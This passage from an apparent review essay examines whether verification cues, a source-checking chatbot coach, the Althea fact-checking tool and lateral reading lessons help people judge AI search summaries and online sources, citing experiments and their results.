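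## Can design or teaching preserve source checking?

Each of the three views suggests a different remedy. If summaries take away practice in comparing sources, designers could build some checking back into the search page. If most people never learned to compare sources, schools would have to teach them. If AI can do most of the comparing, it could guide people through the evidence instead of just giving them a conclusion. Researchers have tried versions of all three remedies, but few retested people later.

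### Reminders and buttons

The easiest change is to add something to an AI's answer that invites people to check it. Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, tested three ways of doing this with 477 people, whose AI assistant gave them misinformation. One group saw only a cue about verifying the answer, a second had to take a step to verify it, a third could choose whether to take that step, and a fourth had no such feature. Within each group, the assistant was more conversational with some people than with others.

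People trusted the more conversational assistant more. Those who used the verification feature rated the information as less credible, which was right because the information was false. But someone who becomes warier of every answer will also doubt the correct ones. The main outcomes were trust and credibility, which don't show whether people can tell correct answers from false ones.

It also matters whether people use such a feature by choice or because they have to. Trattner cites the study when he recommends that researchers record separately whether a way of checking was available, whether it was compulsory, whether the person used it and what evidence they looked at. If only suspicious people press an optional button, they may already have had a low opinion of the answer before pressing it. He also warns that choosing a source card supplied by researchers is not equivalent to checking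 on the open web.

An optional cue may not get many people to check. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) ran a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an answer at once to see which of them affect people's choices. Cues to verify did not make people more likely to verify, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. People were more likely to verify information they already doubted. Knor and colleagues warn that cues may even reduce scrutiny.

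The two studies are compatible, because checking can lower trust in a false answer even if a reminder doesn't get people to check. Making the check compulsory would solve that problem, but it would also slow people down on every search where the summary is right.

### A chatbot that coaches instead of answering

Bink, Risius and colleagues (*Can You Tell Me?*, 2026) tried a more ambitious design, with a chatbot beside the search results that coaches people in checking sources but does not answer the question for them. They asked each of 261 people one of three yes-or-no questions: whether antioxidants help women who have trouble conceiving, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction helps with low back pain. According to Cochrane's reviews of the medical evidence, only melatonin works.

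One group had ordinary search results. A second group also had an AI Overview, which the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer when someone asked the medical question directly. The third group had the same faulty overview and the coach. The coach ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions based on lateral reading and Caulfield's SIFT routine.

| What people had | Correct answers | Opened at least one search result |
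|---|---|---|
| Search results only | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| Search results and a faulty overview | 43.2% | 64.2% |
| Search results, a faulty overview and the coach | 52.2% | 42.4% |

The faulty overview clearly lowered accuracy, but it is uncertain whether the coach undid any of the harm. People with the coach did 9 points better than people with the overview alone, though by a rough calculation, the margin of error for groups of this size is about 15 points either way. Bink and colleagues write that people with the coach matched those who had only search results, because the difference did not pass their strict statistical test. However, the gap was almost 14 points, and the lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that the two groups were equal.

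The coach seems to have taken up time that people would otherwise have spent searching. Of the 92 people who were given it, 89 used it, nearly always before they searched, and their conversations averaged about three minutes. Fewer than half of the group opened a search result. Across all three groups, people who opened at least one result were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for those who opened none, though the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The coach had no access to anyone's queries or results, so its advice depended on what people told it.

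More clicking would not have solved everything, because someone who follows the advice to compare two pages may pick two that say the treatment works, and be no better protected than before. About 40 percent of the result snippets said only that a treatment worked, and about 19 percent said only that it didn't. Among first clicks on snippets that gave one clear answer, 97 percent went to one that said the treatment worked. Participants were right 89 percent of the time about melatonin, but only 42 percent about antioxidants and 33 percent about traction.

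Participants had mixed opinions of the coach. One wrote, "It made me think rather than just searching without thinking." Another told the coach, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Because the study lasted one session, it can't show whether anyone checked sources better afterwards.

### Practice with an AI and practice without one

*Althea* describes a fact-checking system of the same name that searches for evidence about a claim. Its experiment with 961 Americans included a later test. The summary group read the system's verdict along with the sources. The exploratory group chose among tools that could look up a source's record, find published fact-checks, set out the arguments on both sides or break the claim into smaller questions, and they updated their own judgment as the evidence came in. The self-search group checked the claim as they normally would, without the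 system, and a control group read unrelated news.

About ten days later, the researchers asked everyone to judge five new claims without the system.

| Group | Correct in the first session | Correct on new claims ten days later | Came back for the second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 84.0% | 60.8% | 70.6% |
| Exploratory | 83.5% | 58.7% | 74.5% |
| Self-search | 73.2% | 77.1% | 45.8% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% | 67.3% |

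The researchers randomly assigned people to every group except self-search, so the comparison between the AI groups and the news group is the most reliable. The AI helped people a great deal while they had it. Ten days later, they were about as accurate on new claims as people who had only read the news, so one session had neither taught them a lasting skill nor noticeably harmed them. They had also forgotten much of what the AI told them, and accuracy on the claims from the first session fell from about 85 percent to about 58 percent in both AI groups.

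Working through the evidence improved people's later accuracy no more than reading a verdict did. This gives little support to the hope that a better interface will teach people to check, and it is consistent with Trattner's inconclusive comparison of showing the verdict first and asking for a judgment first. The researchers report that the exploratory group kept up its checking habits, but their measure recorded how much people's behaviour had changed since the first session, not in which direction, so it is weak evidence of a lasting habit.

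The self-search group scored 16 points higher than the news group on the new claims. This would strongly support the practice-loss view if practice caused the difference. But the researchers recruited the self-search group later, and fewer than half of its members came back. The weaker ones may have dropped out.

Dropout alone probably can't explain the gap. If people in the self-search group had returned at the same rate as those in the news group, about 69 more would have taken the second test. Those 69 would have had to get only about 28 percent right to bring the group's average down to the news group's, which is worse than guessing among the three answers. The self-search group also stayed ahead of the AI groups in the study's own worst-case analysis.

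There are other possible explanations. The self-search group worked without the system both times, while the AI groups had just lost theirs. It also judged only the five new claims in the second session, while the others judged ten. Some of the claims were recent rumours, and people who joined later had more time to hear that these were false. The researchers also didn't record which pages the self-search group opened, so it is unclear whether its members compared sources at all.

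Even in the first session, people who searched for themselves did 14 points better than the news group. Aslett and colleagues, by contrast, found that searching made people more likely to believe false stories. The choice of claims may explain the difference. Professional fact checkers had already checked the claims in the Althea experiment, so a search could turn up their verdict. In most of the Aslett experiments, the false stories were only a day or two old.

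### Lessons in lateral reading

Teaching has been studied for longer than these interfaces. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) covers 64 controlled experiments on teaching people to assess the credibility of sources, with lateral reading as one of four approaches.

*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known school trial. High school teachers in an urban district gave six one-hour lessons over three months in a compulsory government course. The 271 students in their classes improved significantly more at judging online content than 228 students in ordinary classes. The researchers had earlier tested a draft of the lessons on 441 students, who also improved. Those students' answers and their teachers' comments suggested that the lessons should cover fewer strategies more thoroughly, so the researchers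 gave lateral reading more time in the final version.

In one of the lessons, which Wineburg and colleagues published in full, the teacher first judges the website of the Against Malaria Foundation by its appearance. Its plain design, simple bullet points, prominent requests for money and .com address might all make students suspicious. The students then leave the site in groups and find that it belongs to a well-respected British charity. The students next look at a tweet by Joseph Mercola, a doctor with more than 280,000 followers. He looks trustworthy until they search for him and learn that he sells health products and that the US Food and Drug Administration has warned him three times about illegal claims. Because students see appearances mislead them in both directions, they don't conclude that they should distrust everything.

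In *Lateral reading*, Breakstone, Smith, Connors and colleagues (2021) tested whether students could learn this method online without a live teacher. They added four one-hour modules to a college nutrition course and tested 87 students before and after. The average score rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. Both versions of one task asked students whether a climate change website with fossil fuel funding was trustworthy.

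| What students did with the climate website | Before the modules | After the modules |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the site | 84 | 20 |
| Left the site but did not reach a sound verdict | 1 | 31 |
| Left the site and correctly questioned it | 2 | 36 |

Nearly a quarter of the students still did not read laterally, and almost half of the rest got the answer wrong or rejected the site for an irrelevant reason. The modules therefore changed what students did more than how well they judged what they found. Students practiced on nutrition examples and were tested on politics and social issues, so they did apply the method to new subjects. The study had no comparison group, but anything else in a five-week nutrition course probably would not have led 64 more students to leave a climate website.

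Brodsky and colleagues compared classes with and without lessons in lateral reading. All the classes took the same first-year civics course, taught by four instructors at a large public university. The 136 students who had the lessons spent three sessions learning the method and three practising it, and also had three online assignments. The other 94 had the usual course. About two weeks after the last session, both groups judged four pieces of online content. The table shows the share of students who read laterally and reached the right verdict.

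| Type of content | Students with the lessons | Students without them |
|---|---|---|
| News story | 43.7% | 1.1% |
| Photograph | 28.7% | 1.1% |
| Article on health or medicine | 24.3% | 0.0% |
| Post or video from an interest group | 14.2% | 1.2% |

These are large gains from a very low starting point, but even the students who had the lessons succeeded on only about one problem in four. General knowledge about the media was not enough, since at the start of the course students answered about 74 percent of the questions on how media work accurately, but only 7 percent of students read laterally and reached the right verdict on at least one problem. Students who never read laterally after the lessons had attempted fewer of the online assignments and had trusted Wikipedia more at the start.

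*Measuring what matters*, the study of ninth graders, found a similar limit. After five lessons, about four in ten students still did not leave a climate site to investigate it. In Canada, 2,278 middle and high school students took CTRL-F, a course that teaches the same kind of checking. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues report in *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* that the course made students more likely to prefer the method and to use it.

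All these results come from tests that asked students to judge online content, so they are good evidence that teaching improves this ability, but weaker evidence that students will want to check something when nobody has asked them to.

It is also unclear how long the gains last. Both college studies ended within about two weeks of the last lesson. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a randomized trial with 2,666 adults in Germany. One group learned to investigate news outlets through lateral reading, and another learned to search for evidence about particular claims. Both groups improved slightly at telling reliable from unreliable material, though not on every measure. Two weeks later, they no longer clearly differed from people who had received neither training.

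The untrained group had caught up by the second test, but all the groups improved between the two tests, so this doesn't mean that the trained groups forgot what they had learned. Taking the first test may have given the untrained group practice. The trial also found signs that both kinds of training led people to search for more information. It involved adults across a whole country, so it may be a better guide than the college studies to what a public campaign could achieve.

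Whether the skill carries over to new cases may depend partly on what classes discuss after an exercise. Students who spend the discussion on Joseph Mercola learn not to trust him, but they learn something they can use on other doctors if they discuss how they found out about him. *Conversations After Lateral Reading* analysed discussions from six high school classes with this distinction in mind. *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration* (2026), in the *American Educational Research Journal*, examines how students reason about both sources and claims during such lessons. Working out who runs a site addresses credibility, but comparing sources also requires corroboration, which means checking whether independent sources agree.

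### From websites to AI answers

On the worksheet for the malaria lesson, students have to name the organization behind the information. For an AI summary, that is Google or another AI company, and knowing this barely helps them judge whether a particular sentence is true. A summary has no single author to investigate, so students have to check its claims and the pages it cites.

Caulfield's "SIFT for AI" is the most developed attempt to adapt the method. His lesson about chocolate and memory started with a claim rather than a website. The AI did much of the searching that students do themselves in the malaria lesson, and people spent their effort reading the original paper and weighing the objections.

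According to Breakstone and colleagues, three questions guide fact checkers' judgments. The table adds a first step, choosing a claim, then applies the questions to an AI summary and gives an example of what each step can catch. The table is illustrative and has not been tested as a lesson.

| Fact checkers' question | What to do with an AI summary | Example of what this can catch |
|---|---|---|
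| None (step added for summaries) | Pick out the one claim that matters most | A confident figure inside a longer answer |
| What is the evidence? | Open the cited page and find the passage | The abortion study whose result an AI Overview reversed |
| Who is behind the information? | Leave the cited page and look up its owner | The lobbyist behind minimumwage.com |
| What do other sources say? | Find a second page, ideally one the summary did not cite, and see where it got its information | The conflicting dates for the film *Good Grief* |

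Readers first have to choose which claim to check, because few people will open every page a summary cites. Opening the cited page is probably the easiest step to teach, but it won't expose a mistake that the summary copied from that page.

No published trial appears to have tested whether lessons like these help people catch errors in AI answers. The trials of lateral reading used websites, photographs, posts and articles. Bink and colleagues came closest by putting a coach next to a faulty AI Overview, but the coaching was a three-minute chat, which is a poor substitute for several hours of teaching.

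The existing lessons might carry over to AI summaries. The nutrition students applied what they had learned to climate websites, and looking for a second source works in much the same way whatever the first one was. But the lessons teach people to leave a site they don't know, and a summary at the top of a familiar Google page doesn't look like an unknown site. Knor and colleagues also found that credible sources make people less likely to verify, so students who know how to check a summary may still see no reason to.

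### The objection that people avoid what slows them down

Good designs and lessons help little if people won't tolerate them. Several participants complained that the coach asked too many questions, and one wanted it to answer at least as well as Google or ChatGPT. Before the main experiment with Althea, its developers watched eight people check a claim with ordinary web tools, and many gave up within five minutes. In the main experiment, participants rated their sessions on the recruitment website, and every batch averaged at least 4.4 out of 5 except the self-search group's second, which averaged 3.5. This group did best on new claims, so the most effective practice may also have been the least pleasant, though the 3.5 average comes from only 63 people.

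Other evidence suggests that people will accept some extra effort. Agarwal and Sen's participants clicked more when the extension hid their summaries, but were just as satisfied. In the Althea experiment, people who worked through the evidence found the task no more demanding than did people who read a summary, and they were slightly more likely to return. However, the exploratory version did not improve their later judgments. The effort may have been tolerable because Althea still did most of the work.

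Participants in these studies were also paid and had no rival product to switch to. A search company that made users answer questions before showing a result would risk losing them to one that didn't. Changes that people barely notice, such as hiding the summary until someone asks for it, are therefore more realistic than compulsory questions.

The burden of extra steps also depends on how often people face them. In two weeks, people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment who saw Google as usual made roughly 40 searches that produced a summary. Spending three minutes with a coach on each search would take two hours. After four weeks, the coaching would have taken as long as the college students' entire online course. Extra steps are easier to justify if they apply only to important questions, as in Aral and colleagues' two-click rule, or appear next to a doubtful figure, as the coloured numbers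 did in the SUV experiment.

Lessons avoid part of this problem because schools can make them compulsory, but students can still skip the work. In the civics course that Brodsky and colleagues studied, instructors gave credit for completing three online assignments, regardless of the quality of the answers. Only 35 percent of students attempted all three, and 7 percent attempted none. Those who attempted more did better on the final test, though they may have been more diligent from the start.
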